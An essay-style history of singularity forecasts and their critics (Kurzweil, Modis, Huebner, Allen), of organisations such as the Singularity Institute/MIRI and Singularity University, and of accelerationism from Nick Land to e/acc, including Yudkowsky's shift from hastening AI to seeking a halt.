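Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a business forecaster, reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book for the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) agrees with Kurzweil that individual technologies follow S-curves. But he argues that a chain of technologies also levels off, because the small S-curves line up along a larger one that has its own ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find.

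On this view, the ever quicker paradigm shifts that Kurzweil takes as proof of acceleration can be a sign of exhaustion. In Modis's construction, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. If a technology's generations last 30% as long as its longest one, the technology is either 13% or 87% of the way to its ceiling. Modis tried the method on Microsoft Windows, whose versions had been coming at shorter intervals since Windows XP, and concluded that the technology would be about 70 to 80% exhausted by 2012. Windows 10 then lasted six years before its successor appeared, longer than XP had, so the symmetry he relied on did not hold.

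Modis also tries to estimate how much growth is left. Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee" of the curve, where an exponential seems to shoot upwards. Modis points out that an exponential has no such point, because the apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* adds that exponential growth is common, giving the example of an economy that grows 3% a year and so doubles every 23 years. Modis therefore redefines the knee as the point at which a still-exponential process begins to affect society seriously. He argues that no process does this before reaching about 7 to 13% of its final size, so it can grow at most 14-fold from there.

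The lower limit is a rule of thumb about seedlings and rabbits, supported by three examples: American oil production, world population and Moore's law. Modis could calculate a percentage for Moore's law only by assuming a ceiling. Later progress in computing is hard to reconcile with the rule. In 2001 Kurzweil thought that the steep part was just beginning. Over the next 12 years memory cells alone shrank by well over 14-fold, and computing was still improving at the end of that period.

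Modis's stronger evidence concerns the American economy. Kurzweil had fitted an exponential to US output, and Modis found that an S-curve had about a third of the error, measured by chi-square (1,112 against 3,250). An S-curve can never fit worse, because it becomes an exponential when its ceiling is infinitely high, but the improvement looks too large to be explained by that alone. Output was growing more slowly than it would have on an exponential fitted to earlier decades.

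### Counting milestones

Kurzweil's broadest charts show the intervals between major events shrinking steadily from the origin of life to the personal computer. Some of the data came from Modis, who had gathered 302 milestones from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28, beginning with the Big Bang and ending with the internet and the human genome.

Modis acknowledges that only 12 of the timelines were independent. He had added the dates to one himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the material was as weak as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He also suspects that recent milestones may only seem crowded together because people remember more of the recent past. When someone told him that he should have included Facebook, he questioned whether it belonged.

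Another problem is that Kurzweil's charts plot the gap between events against the time before the present, with both axes logarithmic. Kelly points out on The Technium that a chart of this kind always puts the singularity at time zero, which is "now" in whatever year someone draws it. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replies that he never meant a point of infinity, and compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer has difficulty seeing. This clarifies what he means by the word but does not answer Kelly's objection to the chart.

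Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is therefore inversely proportional to that time. He fitted two curves to the resulting values and used them to forecast when further milestones would occur.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
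| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that the first three milestones predicted by the exponential fit failed to appear, and takes this as confirmation that there is no need for a singularity. This conclusion goes too far because his curve is exponential in the milestone number, not in time. Each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so growth over calendar time is hyperbolic and reaches infinity soon after 2022. Kurzweil's law has finite growth at every date and places the singularity in 2045, so the missing milestones are evidence against a curve that Kurzweil did not propose.

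It isn't clear that these milestones are missing. Someone writing in 2026 could nominate the smartphone for 2009 and the neural-network methods behind current AI for 2015 or 2018, and Modis's method provides no way to determine whether they qualify.

### Fewer inventions per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, claimed that the rate of innovation had been falling since the age of steam. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 important events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. This rate peaked in 1873, while American patents per head of the US population peaked in 1916.

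Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, people would become ever more productive as they had more of it to build on, so the rate of innovation per person should keep rising. If technology had an economic limit, meaning a limit on what is worth making rather than on what physics permits, the rate should follow a bell curve. He fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, and estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

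Huebner's result depends much on dividing by population. He acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but with many more people. Multiplying his fitted rate by the population gives a little over 20 important events a year in 1873 and about 40 around 1980, after which the total falls too. The yearly number of innovations therefore rose for a century after the supposed peak in 1873, while the number per person fell, much as research productivity has fallen in the economists' figures. The fall per person matters to anyone who hopes that progress will need no extra effort, but it doesn't mean that technology slowed in 1873.

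World population is also a poor stand-in for the number of people trying to innovate. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) recorded innovations from Wikipedia articles and found them far more concentrated than people, with a few countries accounting for over half through much of history. When population grows fastest in countries that contribute few inventions, the world average of inventions per person drops even if every country stays as inventive as before. Huebner recognized this problem and offered the American patents as a check. But the patent rate doesn't follow a clean bell curve either. According to Reason (2005), it had halved by 1985 and then climbed back to 75% of its peak by 1999.

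Huebner also allowed that innovation might be approaching the limits of the human brain rather than those of the economy. In that case, he thought, artificial intelligence might reverse the decline, a view close to Good's argument for acceleration.

### The complexity brake

In their October 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed how much would follow from the hardware trend, without challenging the trend itself. They argued that a singularity on Kurzweil's timetable would need a massive speed-up in brain science, and they saw no sign of one. Instead they described a "complexity brake", in which progress in understanding a natural system slows because each deeper step requires more specialised knowledge.

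AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought none of these likely by 2045. Allen and Greaves did not think duplication would remove the need to understand how the brain works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports an analogy that explains why. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

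Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. That essay already contains a partial answer to Allen. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, which leaves roughly 100 million bytes to specify the initial design of the brain. Kurzweil compared this to the size of Microsoft Word. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from repetition and experience, so engineers needn't copy it connection by connection.

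The genome limits how much design there is to discover, but that limit is a poor guide to how hard the discovery will be. A short program can take a long time to understand, and biologists who have the whole genome still can't infer from it how the brain works.

Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 by the third route, creation from scratch. The systems learned from enormous quantities of text and from practice on tasks, and building them required no detailed theory of the brain. Allen may have been right about neuroscience, but it was not the bottleneck. Kurzweil also misjudged the route, since he considered reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling one, though he did mention machines that would learn by reading the world's literature.

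Another version of the argument for a slowdown doesn't depend on the brain. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" argues that AI systems doing research, like human researchers, will use up the easiest discoveries first. AI also needs progress in several components at once, such as search, computation and storage, and any one that is hard to speed up will hold back the rest. In Kurzweil's model, both effects would push θ below 1.

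### The forecasts in December 2026

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain | About 2023 | Missed by a factor of at least 15 |
| Kurzweil | Economic growth rate keeps doubling each decade | 2011, 2021 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | Computers read and make sense of documents on their own | By the 2010s | Right, a few years late |
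| Kurzweil | Robots the size of blood cells scan the brain from inside | About 2030 | No such robots yet |
| Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Modis | Internet use levels off at 72% of Americans | Reached by 2005 | 81% in 2012 |
| Modis | The next great milestone | 2033 | Not yet due |
| Huebner | Innovation per head drops below its Dark Ages maximum | 2024 | No comparable count |

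Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2023 Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, cost about $1,600, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars. By Nvidia's specifications it did about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ at the very low precision that some neural networks can tolerate. It was between 15 and 240 times too slow to match Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Kurzweil had said that even large errors of this kind would move his dates by only a few years. At his predicted growth rate the delay would be three and a half to seven years, but the shortfall is itself a reason to doubt that rate.

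The economic forecast failed much more badly. In January 2001, Kurzweil denied that the 1990s boom had been a bubble and expected the underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every ten years. Starting from the 3.5% he mentions, the economy should have been growing at 7% in 2011 and 14% in 2021. American growth has averaged about 2% a year since then. This is the broadest test the law has had, and it suggests that computing can improve exponentially for decades without making the growth rate of the rest of the economy rise exponentially too.

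Modis did no better with the internet. In 2005 he fitted S-curves to the number of users and concluded that rapid growth had ended. He thought the United States had reached its ceiling of 72%, the European Union would not rise much above 67%, and the rest of the world would climb from 18% to 33% in ten years and then pause. He repeated these figures in 2012, when American use stood at 81%, according to International Telecommunication Union data in Asymco's *On the future of the Internet and everything* (2014). Extrapolations' *100% Internet Penetration* lists estimates of about 45 to 47% for the whole world in 2016, whereas Modis's three ceilings together imply about 37%. He expected growth in poorer countries to resume after the pause, but the pause didn't happen.

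He was right that growth in users must stop somewhere, but he got the level wrong because the early part of an S-curve hardly constrains its ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a more recent case. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to a well-known chart of AI capabilities by the research group METR to forecast future progress, and the next model released exceeded the forecast. The essay recommends studying the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they work out how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Kurzweil at least proposed a process, although its central assumption about knowledge is doubtful.

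Kurzweil's two most famous dates have not yet arrived. In 2005 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell its written conversation from a person's. Many readers found this eccentric then, but it no longer seems so. He based his date for the singularity, 2045, on a hardware forecast. By then, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as many as all human brains perform together, so a trillion dollars of yearly spending would add a billion times that capacity. If hardware is already several years behind his forecast, the same calculation should give a later date. The singularity itself wouldn't necessarily be delayed, because AI has advanced through better training methods as well as cheaper computing.

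### What the law leaves people to decide

Fisher and Severini note that Kurzweil calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", and they treat his work as the most ambitious attempt to show that it must come. Kurzweil insists that the word describes the outcome, not his reason for expecting it, which is competition. When his company improved its speech-recognition software, sales rose. It could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the price, and couldn't give away the one before that. Competitors that kept pace survived, and others went out of business. He writes that "we would have to repeal capitalism" to stop the process.

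Competition of this sort makes a complete halt unlikely, but it doesn't fix the speed, and Kurzweil's own essay contains several reasons to think that people can change it. The double exponential depends on N, and investors, firms and governments decide how much to spend. He attacks the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for high interest rates that he says were destroying trillions of dollars of wealth, though he also claims that the bank has little real power. He opens by jokingly promising readers $40 trillion, on the grounds that share prices would triple if everyone read the essay and believed it. He doesn't expect this to happen quickly, but the joke describes a self-fulfilling forecast, this time among shareholders. The investor Marc Andreessen later called for deliberate acceleration to make sure that the law is fulfilled.

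Kurzweil leaves more room for choice about technology's direction. He was answering Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had proposed that people give up the most dangerous fields of research altogether. Kurzweil thought that banning a field as broad as nanotechnology would drive it underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular capabilities. One guideline he supported asks nanotechnologists not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another would require self-copying devices to fetch their instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them. He also wanted regulators and technical defences, and was encouraged that antivirus software had kept up with computer viruses.

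Modis rejects nearly everything else in Kurzweil's argument, but he too gives deliberate choice little weight. He believes that society restrains runaway trends mostly without anyone intending it. For example, deaths from car accidents in the United States stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades from the 1920s, while the number of cars and the rules of the road changed enormously. Modis thinks that when the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked car makers over safety in the 1960s, he was responding to a small peak in deaths, and that someone else would have done so if Nader had not. He also likens the environmentalists who opposed nuclear power, which had been growing unusually fast, to puppets of deeper forces, though he credits their opposition with slowing its growth considerably.

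## Organisations founded to guide or hasten the singularity

Under Kurzweil's law, people have some influence over the speed of technological development and rather more over its direction. Between 2000 and 2008, people who expected a singularity founded three American organisations to use that influence. The founders disagreed about how much of the process anyone could change.

| Organisation | Founded | What its founders thought people could change | How they meant to change it |
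|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | Which powerful technology arrives first | Build a self-improving AI quickly |
| Acceleration Studies Foundation | 2003 | The direction of change, and part of its speed | Conferences, research and teaching |
| Singularity University | 2008 | How soon people put new technologies to use | Courses for founders and executives |

### Guiding a process that nobody controls

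The futurist John Smart led the Acceleration Studies Foundation, which held three conferences at Stanford University from 2003 to 2005. The first was about acceleration as a universal process, the second about virtual worlds, and the third about artificial intelligence and its rival, the use of machines to amplify human intelligence. Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, spoke at the third. In *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), the page advertising that conference, the foundation said it had a community of 3,100 people and promised them help in "understanding and guiding" accelerating change.

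The foundation taught that humanity "doesn't fully control" this change. It traced acceleration back to shortly after the Big Bang and held that the same process probably occurs wherever intelligent life exists. It named two main drivers: densification, in which important processes move into ever smaller spaces, and dematerialisation, in which information and simulation replace physical activity. Smart later borrowed a distinction from biology between development, which is predictable, as when an embryo grows into an adult, and evolution, which explores and has no fixed result. On this view, acceleration is mostly development, so people can steer it towards humane ends but can't stop it.

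This division would be useful if someone could say in advance which features of technology belong on each side. The Acceleration Studies Foundation admits that scientists have not yet validated the processes it describes. It is still looking for a sponsor for its proposed research project on why computing, storage and energy production improve at such different rates, and where each will level off. That is close to the question Kurzweil and Modis could not resolve.

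The foundation's most concrete product was the Metaverse Roadmap of 2006 and 2007, a study of how virtual worlds and augmented reality might develop over 20 years. Unlike the chip roadmaps, it gave suppliers no common schedule to work to. The foundation then stopped running conferences as newer organisations began to hold them, and turned to research in 2008 and to forecasting courses in 2015. It is now a subsidiary of Smart's Evo-Devo Institute, and its newsletter had 9,400 subscribers in March 2025. There is little sign that the foundation changed the pace or direction of any technology, but its modest aim was mainly to get people to think about acceleration.

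### Teaching executives to expect exponentials

Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize for private spaceflight, founded Singularity University in 2008. It opened the following year at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with Google among its sponsors. It was never accredited and awarded no degrees. It aimed to gather and train leaders who would help develop "exponential technologies" and apply them to humanity's biggest problems, such as hunger and disease.

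The main course was a summer programme that lasted about ten weeks and at first cost $25,000. Students heard lectures on AI, robotics, biotechnology and other fast-moving fields, then formed teams to plan a venture that could help a billion people within ten years. Executives could take a course of about a week for more than $10,000. The central lesson was that a company that plans for linear progress will be too late if progress is exponential. Teachers liked to illustrate this with footsteps. Thirty steps of one metre cover 30 metres, but if each step doubles the distance, thirty steps cover about a billion metres, or almost 27 times round the Earth.

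The lesson assumes that the doubling continues for thirty steps, and it doesn't help executives tell which exponentials are about to flatten. But the university did have a plausible way to speed up technological progress. If executives adopt new technologies sooner, they spend more on them, and in Kurzweil's model spending makes the growth rate rise.

In 2012 the university began converting from a charity into a benefit corporation, a company that pursues profit alongside a stated public purpose. Executive courses, corporate clients and conferences abroad became central to the business, and in 2018 the university raised $32 million from investors. That February, Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation that described an alleged sexual assault of a student by a teacher, theft by an executive and complaints of discrimination. Google had stopped paying for the summer programme. The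 university laid off staff in late 2019, when its chief executive left, and the pandemic then shut down in-person teaching.

Its defenders can point to companies that grew out of the summer programme. Made In Space built the first 3D printer to work aboard the International Space Station, in 2014. Getaround let people rent out their own cars and spread to several countries, though it closed its American business in 2025. Their success doesn't show that the teaching sped anything up. About 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first class, so the university was choosing people who were likely to start companies anyway. Comparing them with the rejected applicants would have been a good test, but nobody seems to have published such a study. The university may also have hastened the adoption of AI somewhat by sending executives home excited about it, but that effect would be even harder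 to measure.

### A word for activists

In 2012, the Singularity Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and gave up the name "Singularity" as well. By then the institute no longer wanted to hasten the singularity.

Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had started by redefining the word "singularitarian". Mark Plus, a member of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, had coined it in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. In a passage quoted on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky recalls asking Plus for ownership of the word, receiving it, and defining it "to involve activism". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) reserved it for people who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to bring that about. He graded this work, counting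 helping when a chance came up as 25%, looking for chances as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%.

He also insisted that the singularity was a natural event and not a destiny, so activists could influence it. Kurzweil later used "singularitarian" more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

The movement was tiny. Its mailing list opened in April 1999, and *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced it for people who wanted the singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky vetted every applicant but was willing to relax the standards for millionaires, because the group was shorter of money than of intelligence. In a message to another list, Yudkowsky (2000) mentioned that John Smart had requested a formal vote on whether to call members "Singularians".

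One of the list's rules barred members from discussing ethics at length, or whether a future was desirable in principle, and sent such questions to the Extropians' list. The rule kept the conversation practical, but it looks more important now than it probably did then, because it meant that the people planning to build a superhuman mind had agreed not to debate there whether they should build one.

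### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's early case for speeding up AI was that it should arrive before nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he argued that nanotechnology, which he expected to allow machines built atom by atom, was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity. He most feared a war fought with such machines, and he saw AI as the best hope of preventing it. He thought somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could decide only which came first.

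The plan was therefore an "interventionist timeline", meant to change the future rather than forecast it. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, and preferred 2005, because he thought those were the likely deadlines for finishing before nanotechnology arrived. Programmers would build a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, which would lead to the intelligence explosion Good had described. Yudkowsky doubted that a private effort could move fast enough, so he proposed creating a whole industry based on AI tools that find bugs and make software cheaper to write. The industry's profits would attract more developers, whose improvements would feed back into the shared system. AI companies eventually built that business using quite different methods.

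Yudkowsky also argued for haste because about 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, all then living, to survive until death became optional. At that daily rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, which is only 0.9% of the six billion alive in 2000. If the AI might kill everyone, a year of extra work that cut the risk by one percentage point would save more people than died in the meantime. The daily deaths therefore justify hurrying only if the project is already very safe, or if waiting brings some other danger, as Yudkowsky believed it did because of nanotechnology.

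He still refused to campaign for slowing nanotechnology. He thought that a ban in the democracies would leave it to rogue states or terrorists, and that politicians who regulated it would soon regulate AI as well. Some people feared AI and placed their hopes in nanotechnology instead, so if each camp tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose. He also could not rule out that AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

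The deadlines of 2005 and 2010 passed without any nanotechnological weapon of the kind Yudkowsky feared. He had allowed that progress might be slower, saying only that nobody could count on it. Still, the error shows how a single guess about a rival technology can make haste seem prudent in a race. The plan also required the AI to be safer than the weapon. Yudkowsky's brief argument for this in *The Singularitarian Principles* was that intelligence can have a conscience.

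### Would a superintelligence be good?

The belief behind that remark predated the plan. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an autobiographical essay from 2008, Yudkowsky describes learning of the intelligence explosion in 1996 and deciding at once to spend his life creating it. When somebody objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought this was plainly false, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality".

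The chimpanzee shows that some moral reasoning requires intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough. A con artist may fully understand what is fair and use that understanding to choose victims.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose that life has a meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others, with probability p. Then

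expected gain from building = p × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

If nothing matters, it makes no difference what anyone does, so the second term is zero and only the case in which something does matter affects the result, however small p is. People have failed for thousands of years to discover what matters, so they need a superintelligence to find out. The objection that a superintelligence might kill everyone also seems to fail, because either killing everyone is right, or there is no right answer and so no reason not to build it.

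The argument rests on a mistaken idea of what "right" means. Yudkowsky assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind that discovered the right thing would feel compelled to do it, and he treated a world without such a universally compelling standard as one in which nothing matters. But people in that world would still prefer to live. Once their preferences count, the second term is no longer zero and could be an enormous loss. The sum also does not address whether a machine that knew what was right would care.

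Yudkowsky noticed the gap indirectly. By his account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him in 2000 that people might not want an AI to kill them even if life were meaningless. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and presumably wanted to live. Taking Atkins's money while ignoring that wish seemed dishonest. So he began devising a fallback morality that programmers could give an AI in case it found none itself. He considered this a small fix to a sound plan, but it forced him to think about how a machine would come to have any particular goal.

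These essays are recollections, and Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't fully trust his memory and couldn't bear to reread his old writing. But the old writing supports his main point. In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he recalls once being sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He marks that belief "probably true", and marks as "unknown" whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. He also suggests that if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating it might still be a goal worth sharing, because dying for something better is less pointless than dying of old age.

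### From building AI to trying to stop it

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute on 27 July 2000, during this change of mind. The institute's tax forms up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features he thought would make such a machine benevolent.

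Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan now included safety, but he was still in a hurry. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how he gave up the idea of an open-source crash programme in 2001 but still meant to start coding as soon as the Singularity Institute had enough money. He had based his whole strategy on the assumption that any step towards superintelligence was good. When he dropped that assumption, he kept the strategy and found new reasons for it. Because his views changed gradually, he says, he never had to admit one large mistake and so never started again from the beginning.

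Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind about speed in late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explains that he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. He had argued for speed on the grounds that if a careful team paused, a careless one would win. But a machine built by the most careful team in the race can still be unsafe, and he decided not to go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe.

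Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years after that essay appeared, objected in the comments that this strategy was risky. He expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve it without a concrete design to work on. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That is true of Yudkowsky's own project, but delaying it would not reduce the danger from other teams, which was Legg's worry.

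The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a different complaint in a 2010 essay. He criticised what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that advanced AI would very probably end the human race unless its builders had first made sure it was friendly. Goertzel accepted that AI carried risks, including existential ones, but said he had never found a clear argument for a claim that strong. He had a point. Yudkowsky had shown that good aims don't follow automatically from intelligence, but not that bad ones are the likely result. To show that, he needs further claims about how hard it is to give a machine good aims and how little room there is for error.

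The first part has held up well. Yudkowsky later restated it as the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a mind of any intelligence can pursue almost any goal. He included it in a list of statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

For years the institute tried to solve the problem itself. Yudkowsky told the charitable funder Open Philanthropy that civilisation wasn't dealing with AI friendliness, "so our mission: just go do it", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). That year the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It spent the next five years mainly on mathematical problems related to alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this work, or anyone else's, would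 succeed in time.

The institute may have hastened AI. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first large investors, through its 2010 summit. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an interest in teasing a critic, and DeepMind might have found funding elsewhere. Still, the institute's warnings drew attention to the technology's power, and it probably sped up AI more by attracting talented people to the subject than through any of its early plans to build an AI.

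MIRI changed course again after the release of ChatGPT made politicians pay attention. It ranked policy and public communication above research, and made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had wanted supporters to resist AI regulation, and to evade it if resistance failed, but his institute now asks governments to impose far stricter rules.

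In 2026 MIRI still holds that position. MIRI (2025) planned to spend the year working out in detail how a halt could function, talking to policymakers and helping others who raise the alarm. It has money troubles. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, had a goal of $6 million, and MIRI reports $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. It has since started a news service called AI StopWatch, and in October it updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. It has also published a response to the AI company heads and more than a thousand employees who have called for a possible slowdown of the industry.

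## Accelerationism, from Nick Land to the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

While the founders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were losing faith in acceleration, other people were making it a political programme. Accelerationism is a family of views that people should speed up technological or capitalist change instead of resisting it. Accelerationists disagree about who, if anyone, directs that change. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks nobody does. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, two left-wing theorists, want society to plan it. Effective accelerationists, who appeared in 2022 and shorten their name to e/acc, want to let markets direct it while helping the process along.

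According to *Nowhere Fast* (2023), white supremacists have also used the word "accelerationism" since the late 2010s for a violent strategy of inflaming social conflict until the system reacts. That strategy concerns social breakdown, not the pace of technology.

### Land's loop

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts from control engineering. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies any change. Land thinks modern history is a positive feedback circuit in which commerce pays for industry and industry gives commerce more to sell. The circuit has no purpose except its own growth, and Land calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master."

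Land takes the idea of accelerating capitalism from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In 1972 they asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, or go further into it and "accelerate the process". Karl Marx had similarly supported free trade in 1848 because he thought it would hasten the revolution. Land drops the goal of revolution and argues that capitalism already destroys and rebuilds itself more thoroughly than any revolutionary could.

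In his most interesting argument, Land suggests that the time available to think about technology is shrinking, whereas people who debate technology usually assume that it will stay about the same. If a society needs T years to reach a decision and a technology doubles in power every d years, the technology grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the decision is made. With a four-year legislative process, that factor is 4 if the doubling time is two years and 256 if it is six months. In the second case, the technology the law was meant to address no longer exists by the time the law passes. Von Neumann had already noticed that human reactions set the pace of large operations, however fast the machines became. Land concludes that decisions will therefore always come too late.

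That doesn't follow, as his own example of the thermostat shows. Someone chooses the temperature beforehand, so nobody has to deliberate each time the room warms up. Governments can also decide in advance, by passing rules that take effect when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, or by giving officials powers they can use quickly. In June 2026 the US government used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models for almost three weeks. That order is hard to explain under Land's theory.

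The loop's speed is also less fixed than he implies. Commerce and industry fed each other throughout the decades when IBM made magnetic disks, but the pace depended on what a few managers thought they could get away with, until competitors forced them to hurry.

Land argues that a left-wing accelerationism, one without capitalism, cannot work because whatever reliably feeds acceleration is capital by its nature. This makes his conclusion true by definition. If a state laboratory with no owners or customers sped up some technology, Land would have to call the laboratory capital, and his claim could no longer be used to distinguish institutions that produce acceleration from those that don't.

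### Speed without direction

Srnicek and Williams (2013), in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, credit Land with seeing more clearly than anyone how capitalism speeds things up, but they say he confuses speed with acceleration. They argue that under capitalism, people move faster and faster within fixed limits. Real acceleration would be "navigational", meaning society would explore what technology could do and choose where to go.

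Srnicek and Williams think capitalism has been holding technology back. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected his grandchildren to work three hours a day. Instead, work spread into the rest of life, firms fought over patents, and the public got slightly better consumer gadgets where it had expected space travel. Srnicek and Williams want to take over the existing networks of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use, rather than destroy them.

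That requires planning, which Srnicek and Williams know has a bad record. They admire Project Cybersyn, a system Salvador Allende's government in Chile built in the early 1970s. It linked factories by telex to a computer in Santiago so that managers could spot shortages and breakdowns quickly. Soviet economists had tried something comparable with linear programming. Srnicek and Williams blame both failures on the politics and technology of the time. They propose combining a central authority ("The Plan") with improvisation from below ("The Network"), and they accept that planners could estimate only a range of likely results.

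Computers are now far more powerful than Allende's, but limited computing power was only part of the difficulty. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it comes into existence only when they have to choose. A faster computer in Santiago would not have given planners knowledge such as what a customer would give up for a better radio. The coup of 1973 ended Cybersyn before anyone could see how well it worked, so the project can't settle the question.

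The complaint about gadgets has also held up badly, because in the decade after the manifesto, large private companies built the AI systems that now prove theorems. Still, the distinction between going faster and choosing a direction doesn't depend on socialism. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar distinction when he proposes speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

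The manifesto's practical goals were popular control of the media, a rebuilt working-class movement, and a network of think tanks modelled on the one that had spread free-market ideas. Left accelerationists made little progress on any of these. In his 2017 introduction, Land said that left accelerationism had merged back into ordinary socialist politics.

### A philosophy that began as a joke

Effective accelerationism began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by the account Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement, reports that the post's author admitted the announcement was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has supported much work on AI safety. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

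The joke found an audience because ChatGPT came out that November and, in March 2023, more than a thousand people, including leading AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months. The New Atlantis points out that this was unusual. Engineers normally promote a new technology while the rest of society catches up, but here some of them were raising the alarm before much harm had happened. Other engineers thought this was timid and called the worriers "decels", for decelerationists. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, were among those who added "e/acc" to their online names or otherwise showed support. E/acc's founders insisted that they had nothing against work to make AI reliable, but objected to basing policy on fear.

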